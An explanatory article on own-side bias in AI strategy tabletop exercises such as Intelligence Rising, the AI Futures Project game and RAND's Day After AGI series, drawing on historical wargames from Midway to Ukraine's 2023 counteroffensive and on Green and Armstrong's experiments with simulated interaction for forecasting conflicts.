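# Own-side bias in AI strategy wargames and tabletop exercises

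## What AI strategy games are and where bias can enter

In a wargame, people make decisions for the sides in a conflict or contest and face the consequences. According to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), wargames date back to late eighteenth-century Prussia, and armies used them to teach strategy at low risk. Companies and governments adopted them later. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried out a role-play about AI strategy in 2017, and other organisations have since run hundreds of AI games. These games appeal partly because there is no past race between great powers for advanced AI, so people who want to study one have to act it out. Without a historical record, organisers and players rely on their own beliefs, and the results are hard to check.

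A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game in which participants respond to an unfolding scenario around a table or online. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places it between a decision game, which takes an hour or two and consists of a prompt and some questions, and a full-scale wargame, which usually runs for several days and may take a year to prepare. The AI exercises described below are all tabletop exercises, so a very small staff does most of the jobs.

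### Who sits where

Military wargames name the roles by colour. The blue team plays the host's own side, and the red cell, which can be people or software, plays the adversary. The white cell runs the game and adjudicates, meaning it decides what happens as a result of the players' moves. In a tabletop exercise, one facilitator often leads the discussion and adjudicates too. Whoever runs the game can also give the players an inject, a scripted event or piece of information such as a report of a cyberattack.

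Not every exercise fills every seat. In a one-sided exercise live players represent a single side, and every opponent exists only in the script.

### Three families of AI exercise

Intelligence Rising grew out of the 2017 role-play. It typically has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, the teams negotiate. Each team then commits to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among possible AI advances. It does this without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep its own choices secret. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, sometimes with dice, and describes the new state of the world. The most advanced level of AI in the game is called radically transformative AI (RTAI). Between September 2020 and July 2024, three of the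 game's designers facilitated the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyse.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human researchers by the end of 2027. Its tabletop exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people, and the group has run it more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. The game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Players take roles such as the US president, and one plays the AI.

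RAND, an American research organisation, runs the Day After AGI series. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which on one common definition means AI that matches or beats people at every intellectual task. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as two turns over two hours, with 10 to 16 participants. In the runs it reports, the participants played the senior officials on the US National Security Council's Principals Committee. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In each turn, an expert briefs the group on a crisis, and the participants ask questions, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and settle on advice for the president. The second turn brings a new development, usually for the worse, which RAND has written in advance. These runs are one-sided, with nobody playing Beijing or the AI.

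By October 2025 RAND had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios, according to Girven, who writes for the centre behind the series. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report later sessions in the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

### What people get wrong, and about whom

Own-side bias is a convenient label for several kinds of systematic error about one's own actor, an opponent or the AI. These errors come from who designs, plays, judges or sponsors a game. A player who plays badly in one game is not biased in this sense, but if players misjudge China in the same direction game after game, the cause is something other than chance.

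Some of these errors have established names. Mirror-imaging, a term from intelligence analysis, means assuming that an opponent has the same reasoning and values as one's own side. Political scientists use "threat inflation" for a government's exaggeration of the danger from a rival. Anthropomorphism means crediting a machine with human motives. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) uses "pathologies" for the ways a wargame as a whole can go wrong.

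Players can misjudge even their own side. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even US citizens were not adept at switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Intelligence Rising holds a US election every two turns, so this weakness can change the course of a game. A blue team can also overestimate or underestimate its government's speed and unity.

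Players also misjudge adversaries in both directions. An American playing China who treats an export ban as an opening bid, because Washington would mean it that way, is mirror-imaging. Overrating an adversary is easier to miss, since it can pass for prudence or respect. Players of Intelligence Rising, most of them from Europe and North America, tended to portray China as a consistent and fairly responsible actor, more predictable than the United States. They may be right, or China's government may look more orderly to them because they rarely see its internal quarrels. The same players were more comfortable in Western roles, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

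Scenario writers can overrate an adversary before anyone plays. RAND's Two Moonshots scenario begins with China announcing a $200 billion drive to reach AGI within twelve months. That premise is reasonable for rehearsing an American response, and becomes an error only if participants treat the game as evidence of Chinese intentions.

The AI system is the most unusual of the three targets because no player can be one. Adler, who played the AI in the AI Futures exercise, admits in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would have been. A human stand-in may make the AI too weak or too human, and a designer who already expects disaster may make it too hostile.

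The "own side" is also harder to identify in an AI game than in a navy's wargame, where it is the navy. The hosts of an AI exercise may be united by shared opinions as much as by country. All five conference games in the Intelligence Rising sample took place at effective altruism gatherings, and many members of that movement work on AI risk. At Adler's table, one participant played the whole "AI safety ecosystem". Hosts like these may go easiest on their own theory of how AI will develop.

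### Five points of entry

Errors can enter an exercise through scenario design, casting, play, adjudication and reporting.

Scenario designers settle much of a game before play begins. The AI Futures Project defends its opening position on the grounds that AI companies are unlikely to become secure enough to stop China in the near future, and that April 2027 is the last point in its scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. Still, players must accept the theft as a fact and cannot test it. More than a dozen earlier exercises also informed *AI 2027*, and the exercise now begins inside that scenario. If later games resemble the scenario, the resemblance is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate.

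The choice of players determines whose knowledge a game draws on. Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, 7 in the United States, a handful elsewhere in Europe, one in Singapore and eight online. None took place in China. Groups mostly came by word of mouth, and the authors acknowledge that this left the players clustered socially and geographically. One-sided exercises have a related problem, because no one plays the adversary and so no player can object that the script misrepresents that side.

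Once play begins, a player's role also biases their judgement. Avin and colleagues cite two experiments that show this. Cyert, March and Starbuck gave people the same data and got significantly different forecasts depending on the role each person had to act out. Babcock and colleagues found that people interpreted the same briefing material differently depending on their assigned side. Play can therefore be biased even when the scenario is fair and the players are well chosen. This effect can be useful in a game, because real officials' roles shape their views too. It does harm when a player's partisan reading ends up in the findings as an assessment.

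Bias can enter through adjudication because the facilitator's beliefs affect how players' moves turn out. In the early, unstructured version of Intelligence Rising, outcomes depended heavily on what Avin and colleagues call the facilitator's "world model". They tried to correct for this by keeping up with AI research and by holding a debrief in which players could dispute how the facilitator had resolved their moves. Later versions have more rules, but these also reflect their designers' beliefs. When the US team tries to nationalise an AI company, for example, the facilitator imposes extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. This is sensible, but it means that when Chinese teams nationalise companies more easily, some of the difference comes from the designers' view of the two political systems.

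Bias can enter when a game is reported, because someone has to decide what it was about. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design the game, ran it, supplied the reflections for the study and co-wrote the paper, and they list this among the paper's limitations. They had filled in the standard record form for 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. RAND's use of dedicated notetakers is better, but the notetakers also record capabilities that the discussion only implies participants would want, and RAND's analysts then choose the key issues. Both steps leave room for the host's own interpretation.

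An assumption built into a game's design can later be reported as a finding. The designers of Intelligence Rising built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, and later reported that in most games the companies outpaced the governments. The result is still informative, since players were free to act early and mostly didn't, but we can't tell from the games alone how much of it came from the players and how much from the rules. In the extreme case, an exercise is self-confirming, meaning that its result would have been much the same whether or not its hosts' assumptions were true.

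### Games that teach and games that produce findings

How much bias matters depends on what the game is for. A teaching game succeeds if the players come away understanding something better, and a simplified or even slanted scenario may serve that purpose well. For example, a flight simulator can train pilots well even if it produces more engine failures than real flying does, although it would be a bad source of statistics on engine failure.

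Ellie Bartels, a game designer and researcher at RAND, sorted the games that inform policy into four types in 2020. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise them:

- System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a problem and of how it may evolve.
- Alternative conditions games vary the circumstances, to see how decisions change with them.
- Innovation games look for new options that break with the status quo.
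- Evaluation games judge what participants do against a normative standard.

Bias affects each type of game differently. A system exploration game is meant to collect experts' beliefs, including their prejudices, so the mistake is to report those beliefs as facts about the world. An alternative conditions game can tolerate a good deal of bias if it is equally strong in every condition, because the comparison cancels it out. In an innovation game, an idea can be good whoever proposes it, so the main danger is an adjudicator who rules out unfamiliar ideas. The result of an evaluation game depends mainly on the standard used, which the host usually supplies.

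The AI exercises do not fit neatly into this scheme. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game, but they draw policy recommendations from it. The AI Futures Project values its exercise for informing its own thinking as well as its guests'. Girven describes RAND's aim as "not prediction but preparedness", yet RAND's reports list capabilities in which the US government might invest. These uses are legitimate, but a game built to make people take a danger seriously is poorly suited to measuring that danger, so readers need to know what kind of claim they are reading. Even a game built for research may not produce conclusions. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors that broad questions tend to yield topics for further analysis, while focused questions tend to yield hypotheses.

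### How to show that a game is biased

To show that a game is biased, one needs a standard to compare it with, and four are available. Neither an odd result nor a homogeneous group of players is evidence of bias.

Later events are the most natural standard for judging a game. Intelligence Rising's designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, partly to unsettle players. By 2024, to what they call their chagrin, the faster version had proved surprisingly accurate. The comparison exposed an error in the designers' forecasts of AI progress rather than in the game. The opening position of the AI Futures exercise can be checked the same way in April 2027. The weakness of this standard is that a game can follow a plausible path that the world happened not to take. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of bias, and a run of mismatches in one direction is much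 stronger evidence.

Researchers can test for errors about an adversary by comparing players' choices with the behaviour of real members of the other side. For China, they can seat Chinese officials or scholars in the Chinese role, or look at decisions that Beijing has actually made. Neither comparison is perfect, since an official may perform for a foreign audience, but both are much better than asking a second group of Westerners whether the first group's portrayal of China looked realistic.

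In a randomised comparison, researchers randomly assign people to a role or to a version of a scenario. With enough people, the groups are otherwise alike, so any lasting difference between them comes from the role or the version. This is the best way to find out what causes a bias, but it doesn't by itself show which group was right.

Reruns with other people or other rules are the cheapest option, and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, urges analysts to look for patterns across many games. Smith and colleagues ran one scenario four times with different participants. Most participants were analysts in three of the runs, and all were current or former government officials in the fourth. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, which makes the results slightly harder to compare. A larger problem is that all four groups read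 nearly the same script, which may explain why they agreed. Changing the participants tests whether the results depend on who is playing. Testing the design or the adjudication requires a different opening position or a facilitator who learned the game elsewhere. The Intelligence Rising sample has 43 games but only three facilitators, who regularly traded lessons.

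## Military wargames compared with what happened later

The crises that AI exercises depict have not happened, but wars have followed a few military games closely enough for a comparison. The five cases below run from 1942 to 2023. In Japan's wargame for Midway and in Millennium Challenge 2002, umpires disallowed a move by the adversary. Designers at RAND and a team at Marine Corps University overrated Russia, and the Americans who helped plan Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive overrated an ally. The errors overlap, since the Japanese officers who planned Midway also overrated their own fleet.

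### Moves that umpires disallowed

In the spring of 1942 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, planned to seize Midway, an atoll northwest of Hawaii, and destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. His officers wargamed the plan aboard the battleship Yamato in early May. According to *Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016), the planners assumed that the American fleet would be at Pearl Harbor, would not sail until the attack on Midway had begun, and would then need three days to get there. *Battle of Midway* (Cox, 2017) quotes the Japanese operations order: "the enemy lacks the will to fight". The planners also counted on having six carriers, which Yamamoto thought could handle anything.

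The umpires set aside two results, which popular accounts often merge. The first concerned the American carriers. The red cell, which here played the United States, brought these carriers up early, attacked the Japanese carriers from the flank and badly damaged them. An umpire declared the move "impossible", removed the American carriers and had the turn replayed, despite tearful pleas from the officer who had made the move. Hanson gives this account, drawing on Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully's history *Shattered Sword* and on the Japanese writer Masataka Chihaya, but does not name the umpire. Cox, writing as director of the US Navy's history command, describes the same ruling and adds that the player had done exactly what Admiral Chester Nimitz later did.

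The second and more famous ruling concerned a simulated attack on the carriers by bombers based on Midway. An umpire, Lieutenant Commander Masatake Okumiya, threw dice, counted nine hits and ruled that the carriers Akagi and Kaga had sunk. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, Yamamoto's chief of staff and the senior umpire, cut the hits to three, which saved the Akagi. The Kaga stayed sunk at first, but according to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!*, it was afloat again when the officers played the next operation, against New Caledonia and Fiji.

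This story comes from a book that Okumiya wrote with Mitsuo Fuchida, the pilot who had led the attack on Pearl Harbor. Rob Doane, the museum's curator, warns that no other account corroborates it, that no records of the game survive, and that Fuchida was wrong about important parts of the battle. Fuchida claimed that a Japanese counterstrike was minutes from take-off when the American dive-bombers arrived, but the planes were still in their hangars. Doane treats Fuchida as the only eyewitness, but Hanson identifies Okumiya as the umpire whom Ugaki overruled, which makes the story somewhat better supported than Doane suggests. It still rests on a single book, and Okumiya is hardly a neutral witness, since Ugaki was his superior and had thrown out his ruling.

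Ugaki may also have been right to reduce the nine hits. In the real battle, American B-17 bombers dropped more than 320 bombs on Japanese ships, by Cox's count, and hit none of them. High-level bombers of that period could seldom hit a ship manoeuvring at speed, so nine hits was either a freak dice roll or a fault in the rules, and cutting the number made the game more realistic. Peter Perla argued along these lines in *The Art of Wargaming*, in a passage reproduced in *Japanese Midway Wargame* (Galarneau, 1991). Perla thought the real failure was that the planners did too little about the danger of an ambush by American carriers, which had come up in the game.

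According to Hanson, Yamamoto himself asked at the end of the Midway wargame what the Japanese carriers would do if the American fleet caught them while their planes were away attacking Midway. Fuchida and Okumiya do not name the questioner, but they say Ugaki pressed the point. Commander Minoru Genda, the carrier force's air officer, answered with a slogan that means roughly "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto then told Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who led the carriers, to hold back half of his level bombers, armed with torpedoes for use against ships. He gave the order only verbally, and the plan hardly changed. Nagumo had doubts about the whole operation but did not raise them. He said in private that he would rather die at Midway than be branded a coward.

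Some of the planners' assumptions failed before the fleet sailed. Fighting in the Coral Sea on 7 and 8 May left two of the six carriers unable to take part, and Hanson finds no sign that these losses led anyone to re-examine the plan. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway* (2009), a final session that ended on 25 May exposed a gap in the planned air search.

On 4 June the American carriers were waiting northeast of Midway because Nimitz's codebreakers had told him where the Japanese were going. Nagumo had begun to rearm his reserve planes for a second strike on the island, against Yamamoto's order. American dive-bombers wrecked three of Nagumo's four carriers that morning and the fourth late that afternoon. If Nagumo had obeyed the order, he might have sunk more American ships, but Hanson thinks he would almost certainly not have saved his own. Ugaki wrote in his diary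 that past successes had made the Japanese conceited, and that they had not studied how to respond to a flank attack.

The umpire who ruled the ambush impossible had some excuse, since he could not have known about the codebreaking. But an umpire can allow a move he thinks unlikely, and allowing this one would have made the officers work out a response while they still had a month to prepare it.

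The same navy had handled a wargame better the year before. In the September 1941 game for the attack on Pearl Harbor, Captain Kanji Ogawa, an intelligence officer and former attaché in Washington, led the red cell. His patrols found the raiders, and his forces disrupted both waves of the attack and sank two Japanese carriers. The planners accepted the result, moved the approach to the north, added a fast run south by night, and played again. Even then, nobody planned for the American carriers being away from port, as they turned out to be. Hanson attributes the contrast with Midway to the string of victories in between. Yamamoto's grave reservations about war with the United States in 1941 may also have given him more reason to want a real test.

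In Millennium Challenge 2002, American umpires had to decide what to do after their own side's fleet was sunk in the game. The exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 military personnel, with live manoeuvres at nine sites and computer simulation at 17. U.S. Joint Forces Command hosted it to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that superior information and tight coordination would let American forces overwhelm an enemy quickly. The game was set in 2007. U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) describes the setting as Iran, with a regime that apparently behaved more like Iraq's. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force and played a general who controlled the south of the country.

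Van Riper set out his complaint in unusual detail in a report he wrote for his superiors three days before the exercise ended. The government kept it secret until 2024, when the National Security Archive (2024) publicised its release. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) starts with what the designers gave each side. Van Riper had to justify every Red capability in detail, while Blue received weapons that were not yet in service. By his reckoning, Blue fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than could have existed, even if the first batch of 50 had arrived a year early. Red could not start significant attacks at night or hinder Blue's forces as they moved into the Gulf before play began.

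The white cell also expected Red to switch to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had destroyed the main network, which would have let Blue listen in. Van Riper instead used couriers for his most sensitive messages and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. He calls the white cell's expectation mirror-imaging, and says that correcting it took detailed briefings on his methods.

Red then received a demand to comply with eight conditions by a fixed hour. Van Riper took the deadline as the time of the invasion and struck first, with a combined attack by ships, aircraft and missiles. According to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the attack sank nineteen American ships within ten minutes, including the aircraft carrier. The white cell ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship. Van Riper says the white cell worked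 backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

A fault in the simulation favoured Red by preventing Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience in surface warfare, who had assessed the damage independently, redid his assessment without the hits by air-launched missiles. Only one more ship, the cruiser Antietam, survived. The fault therefore cannot explain the gap between his count and the white cell's.

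From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders to Red's chief of staff. In one of the messages Van Riper reproduces, Red's air-defence units were ordered to switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes" so that the landings could go ahead. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, the white cell had Red script a surrender on two of them. The director refused a request to use chemical weapons because it did not suit the personality written for Red's commander. Blue's intelligence could not find that commander in the simulation, so the white cell scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August. Van Riper stepped down as commander but stayed as an adviser.

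The organisers did not deny that they had constrained the opposing force. General William Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, called the event an experiment built around an exercise and said that the opposing force was "freethinking" but "not unconstrained" at a September news briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Thousands of troops were there in person, their training time was precious, and the services needed some of the equipment back for operations after the September 11 attacks. A real parachute drop could not be reset in moments like a simulated ship. Nextgov (2002) reported that General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also distinguished between an experiment and a free-play exercise. Zenko (2015) called the event a "corrupted military exercise" in the subtitle of *Millennium Challenge*, but has since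 told Jones that refloating the fleet made sense if the rest of the programme depended on it.

That defence justifies the restart, but not Kernan's earlier public statements that the exercise was "free play" and that Van Riper could win. Nor does it justify treating the later, scripted battles as a test. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Van Riper thought that after the scripting it could count only as training. Kernan's recommendations were more cautious than the report. Even after a win that the hosts had arranged, he put forward only two of the four main concepts. He held back effects-based operations and operational net assessment, the same two whose benefits Van Riper had failed to see.

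It is hard to compare this game with what happened later. Jones presents the sinking of the fleet as a foretaste of the 2003 Iraq war, in which American forces struggled against low-tech opponents. The link is loose, because Van Riper attacked warships at sea and the American forces in Iraq struggled on land. Hanson quotes General William Wallace, who commanded the US Army's V Corps in the invasion, as saying "This wasn't the enemy we wargamed against". Critics soon connected the remark with Millennium Challenge, but Hanson says they took it out of context. Van Riper's documents are good evidence that umpires protected Blue, but they don't establish whether a real fleet would have sunk.

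### Adversaries overrated

The Japanese and American hosts in those two cases wanted their plan or concept to succeed. Hosts who study defence may instead make the opponent too strong, because a weak opponent makes for an uninformative game. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, RAND ran years of tabletop wargames, mostly about how NATO would defend the Baltic states. In the games, Russian ground forces greatly outnumbered the defenders and had an even larger advantage in tanks and artillery. The designers also assumed that Moscow would prepare seriously for a war against NATO. The Russian side often won its battles, though sometimes only after hard fighting.

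Russia did much worse when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 than it had in RAND's wargames. In the middle of that year, nine RAND researchers who had all helped to design or run the games met to work out why. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) reports that Russian troops were worse trained and equipped than expected, and that supply problems began very early in the war. The Russian army was also unable to use on a large scale some capabilities it had shown on a small scale in Syria and eastern Ukraine.

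Only some of these findings count against the Baltic games. An army that could not keep its columns supplied on the way to Kyiv would probably struggle to do so on the way to Riga, and the researchers now question whether Russia could have sustained the fast advance shown in the games. But the 2022 offensive also went badly because Russian planners expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse and so did not organise for a real fight. Russia might not repeat that mistake if it attacked NATO, and Gentile and colleagues warn against assuming that it would. Since Russia never attacked the Baltic states, nobody can say how much of the gap between the games and the 2022 offensive came from misjudging the Russian army and how much from comparing two different wars.

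The researchers were also assessing their own work, so they had an interest in explanations that did not fault their methods, such as that Russia's plan was unusually foolish. They did publish findings about Russian capability that reflected badly on them, and they recommend that designers explain their assumptions to everyone who will use a game's results.

A team at Marine Corps University began with much the same overestimate of Russia but abandoned it during play. The university had held a four-day game shortly before the invasion, and its organisers say it predicted almost all of Russia's major movements in the first week. As the war entered its second month, they reopened the game to look a year ahead. James Lacey, Tim Barrick and Nathan Barrick described this second game for West Point's Modern War Institute. The second game's advisers included officers from the United States and other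 NATO countries, two experts on Russian decision-making, and a retired colonel who had served on Ukraine's general staff.

The team assumed at first that the size of Russia's forces would wear down Ukraine's army within four months and lead to the occupation of the whole country. They had planned to spend most of the game on resistance behind Russian lines. In play, Russia soon proved too weak to get that far, and the front held. The hosts dropped the resistance scenario and continued the game from the existing front. By the end, every team predicted an indefinite stalemate unless the two governments negotiated a settlement.

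Much of the reasoning was about vehicles, which neither side could replace in large numbers. One calculation started from reports that Ukraine had more than 50 armed drones on near-constant patrol. If one in ten destroyed a vehicle each day, Russia would lose about 5 a day, 150 a month and 1,350 by Christmas, not counting losses to anti-tank missiles. The figures were rough, but anyone at the table could challenge them. In Millennium Challenge, by contrast, nobody on Blue's side could have known which of Red's losses came from the simulation and which from an email.

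The game's main forecast held up. In December 2023 the war was still going on, and Ukraine's most senior officers were calling it a stalemate. Some details were less accurate. The player in the role of Vladimir Putin overruled his generals, who wanted to concentrate on the east, and sent the reserves towards Odesa, although the real Russian leadership had just announced an eastern strategy. The game ended with Ukraine growing stronger but still unable to retake lost ground, whereas the real Ukrainian army had recovered territory in both the north and the south by late autumn 2022. The paper also described a rapid collapse of the Russian economy as likely if sanctions stayed in place, but this did not happen.

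The game may deserve only limited credit, because its players had already seen a month of real fighting, which contradicted most predictions of a quick Russian victory. An attentive reader of the news might have reached the same conclusion without playing. Still, unlike Ugaki and the white cell in 2002, the hosts gave up the theory and topic they had started with when play went against them.

### An ally overrated

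By the end of 2022, the West had more confidence in Ukraine and less respect for the Russian army. Over the following months, Ukrainian, American and British officers held eight major tabletop wargames to plan a counteroffensive. The Washington Post's *Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine* (2023) reported that General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Oleksandr Syrsky, who commanded Ukraine's ground forces, attended several. Babel's *The Ukrainian and American military held cabinet exercises* reported at the time that General Christopher Cavoli, NATO's commander in Europe, praised "phenomenal" adaptability after one round in March.

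American officers favoured a massed armoured attack along a single line south to the Sea of Azov, to cut Russia's land route to Crimea. They believed that Ukraine could do this with the troops and weapons it had. In the best case simulated, Ukrainian forces would reach the sea in 60 to 90 days. Mazurenko (2023), in *US and the West insisted on Ukraine's targeted counteroffensive*, adds that projected losses in the games were 30 to 40 per cent of soldiers and equipment. According to The Washington Post, Western officials said that the games "affirmed their assessment" of the plan, a result that should concern a sponsor. American intelligence agencies were less hopeful and put the odds of success at about even.

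The attack began in early June. The Washington Post's *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls* follows the 47th Mechanised Brigade, a new unit with American armoured vehicles. About 70 per cent of its soldiers had never been in combat. The brigade was meant to advance nearly nine miles to the village of Robotyne in the first 24 hours. A captured Russian map showed more than 20,000 mines on one stretch of front about four miles long and four miles deep. Vehicles that swerved away from missile fire hit mines and blew up. On the fourth day General Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's top commander, halted the massed assaults and sent soldiers forward on foot in groups of about ten.

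Ukraine took Robotyne on 28 August. Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukraine's counteroffensive failed* (2023) puts the advance at 20 kilometres after 100 days, and at the start of December it was still only about 12 miles (19 kilometres). By then Ukraine had retaken some 200 square miles and was far from the sea.

The two governments disagreed about the reasons. American officials pointed out that Ukraine had not followed their preferred plan. The Pentagon wanted to start in mid-April, before Russia could dig in further, and to concentrate on the southern line. Ukraine waited until June and attacked on three lines, with about half its active brigades in the north and east. The Americans also faulted Ukrainian units for relying on drones instead of ground scouts to find mines.

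Ukrainian officials replied that their allies had asked them to fight in a way no Western army would attempt without control of the air. Mazurenko reports that they complained that some promised vehicles came late or arrived unfit for combat, while the Pentagon blamed poor maintenance. They also thought the Americans had not understood what cheap drones had done to armoured warfare. One senior Ukrainian officer concluded that wargaming "doesn't work".

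Ukraine attacked later than planned and along three lines instead of one, so the attack's failure does not strictly refute the forecast. The first four days are better evidence, because they included a massed armoured assault of the kind the Americans had recommended, at the place they had recommended, and it broke down in the minefields. Dmitry Kuznets, the military analyst interviewed in Meduza's *Not one Western general would fight without air superiority*, argues that a commander under artillery and drone fire can coordinate a battalion at most. He notes that Russia's big armoured attacks on Avdiivka that October also broke up into small-group actions. Since the Russian army ran into the same trouble, battlefield conditions probably mattered more than Ukraine's choice of three lines. Starting in April might still have helped, because the defences would have been thinner.

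Two misjudgements seem fairly well established. The Washington Post concludes that Washington overestimated how far Ukrainian units could be turned into a Western-style force in a few months, and that many people in Ukraine and the West underestimated Russia's ability to recover from defeat. The first resembles mirror-imaging of an ally, since the planners imagined Ukrainians fighting as Americans would, but without the aircraft. The forecast of losses may have hidden a similar error. Players in Germany could accept losing a third of the force and press on to the sea, but Zaluzhny, who would have had to live with those losses and could not easily replace the equipment, stopped after four days.

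Ukrainian officers took part in these games, so including the people concerned is not enough to prevent the error. In little more than a year, Western planners went from expecting Russia to conquer Ukraine to expecting Ukraine to break through Russia's defences. The 2022 players had underrated Ukraine's ability to attack, which the 2023 planners then overrated.

### Why famous cases give no error rate

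These five cases cannot show that wargames usually mislead their hosts, because of how they became well known. Hanson explains that he chose Midway because he needed a game that had surviving sources and was followed by a real battle. Armed forces keep their war plans secret, and historians of a campaign seldom spend long on the games that preceded it. Few games meet both conditions, and there is no reason to think that those few are typical.

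A wargame can be compared with a later battle only if that battle happens. Games that persuade their hosts to abandon a bad plan therefore drop out of the record, while games that fail to do so may end up in textbooks. In February 1942, three months before the Midway game, the Japanese navy gamed an attack on the British in India, an idea that Ugaki favoured. The results were poor, and the navy did not pursue the idea. The game may have saved Japan from a disaster, but it is rarely discussed because there was no battle to compare it with.

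Scandal also affects which exercises become well known. Millennium Challenge is famous because a retired general lost his temper and the press heard about it, and Jones then waited eleven years for the government to release his report. Other exercises may have had equally pliant umpires but drawn less attention because their red cells were more patient. Retelling also makes the cases look more alike than they were. By September 2002, StrategyPage (2002) was already comparing the refloated American fleet with the refloated Japanese carriers and saying that the Japanese umpires had come to regret their decision. Yet the real battle bore out the Japanese game's ruling on the bombers.

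People also remember successful games selectively. The US Naval War College's games of the 1920s and 1930s are highly regarded for preparing officers for the Pacific war, but the Hoover Institution points out that they largely missed Japanese skill at night fighting and the kamikaze attacks. The organisers of the 2022 Ukraine game reported the success of their first game themselves, and a team whose forecast had failed would have had less reason to write an article.

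These cases show that each of these errors occurs and suggest how, but they don't show how often, or whether hosts more commonly overrate their own side or the enemy. To find out, someone would have to score every game that one office ran over a fixed period, including the unremarkable ones, using forecasts written down in advance.

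## Experiments on predicting another side's decisions

J. Scott Armstrong and Kesten Green tested whether people forecast decisions in smaller conflicts better by thinking about the conflict or by acting it out. They took real disputes, most of them about pay or business, asked people what the parties would decide, and counted the correct answers. In the second method, which they call simulated interaction, different people play the parties against one another.

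### How the experiments worked

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, pools results for eight conflicts. In one, Dutch artists occupied a museum to demand government support. In another, Iraq and Syria massed troops in 1975 in a dispute over water from the Euphrates. Three were pay disputes involving nurses, American footballers and a single office employee. The rest concerned a plan to sell household appliances through supermarkets, a steelmaker's investment in new plants, and a hostile bid for a telephone company. The researchers changed names and details so that participants would not recognise the cases. Each forecaster chose from a short list of decisions, and a random choice would have been right 28 per cent of the time on average.

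People using unaided judgement read a description of a dispute and picked the most likely decision. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes simulated interaction, in which each player read and adopted one role before reading about the dispute. The players then met and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, and their decision counted as the forecast. The nurses' dispute had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, whose help the parties had to accept if they had not settled within 30 minutes. Most players were university students, and a session usually took about an hour.

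Green also wrote to 558 addresses of specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Twenty-one specialists sent forecasts, and two more joined for the later conflicts. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) used experts in the subject matter. Industrial relations specialists received the employment disputes, for example, and specialists in conflict management received all eight cases. The table combines the two sets of results.

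| Conflict | Chance | Students, unaided | Experts, unaided | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' sit-in | 17% | 5% | 10% | 6% | 29% |
| Footballers' pay | 25% | 13% | 18% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 38% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company bid | 25% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel investment | 33% | 35% | 36% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 31% | 43% | 60% |
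| Euphrates water | 33% | 51% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 73% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 32% | 31% | 62% |
| Number of forecasts | | 354 | 106 | 101 | 105 |

Students who acted out a conflict, a method called simulated interaction, predicted decisions correctly about twice as often as anyone who only thought about it, and they were the most accurate in every case. Experience didn't help the experts. Those with less than five years in conflict management were right 36 per cent of the time, and those with more were right 29 per cent of the time. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate the methods would be. The typical guess was higher for game theorists (50 per cent) than for simulated interaction (40 per cent).

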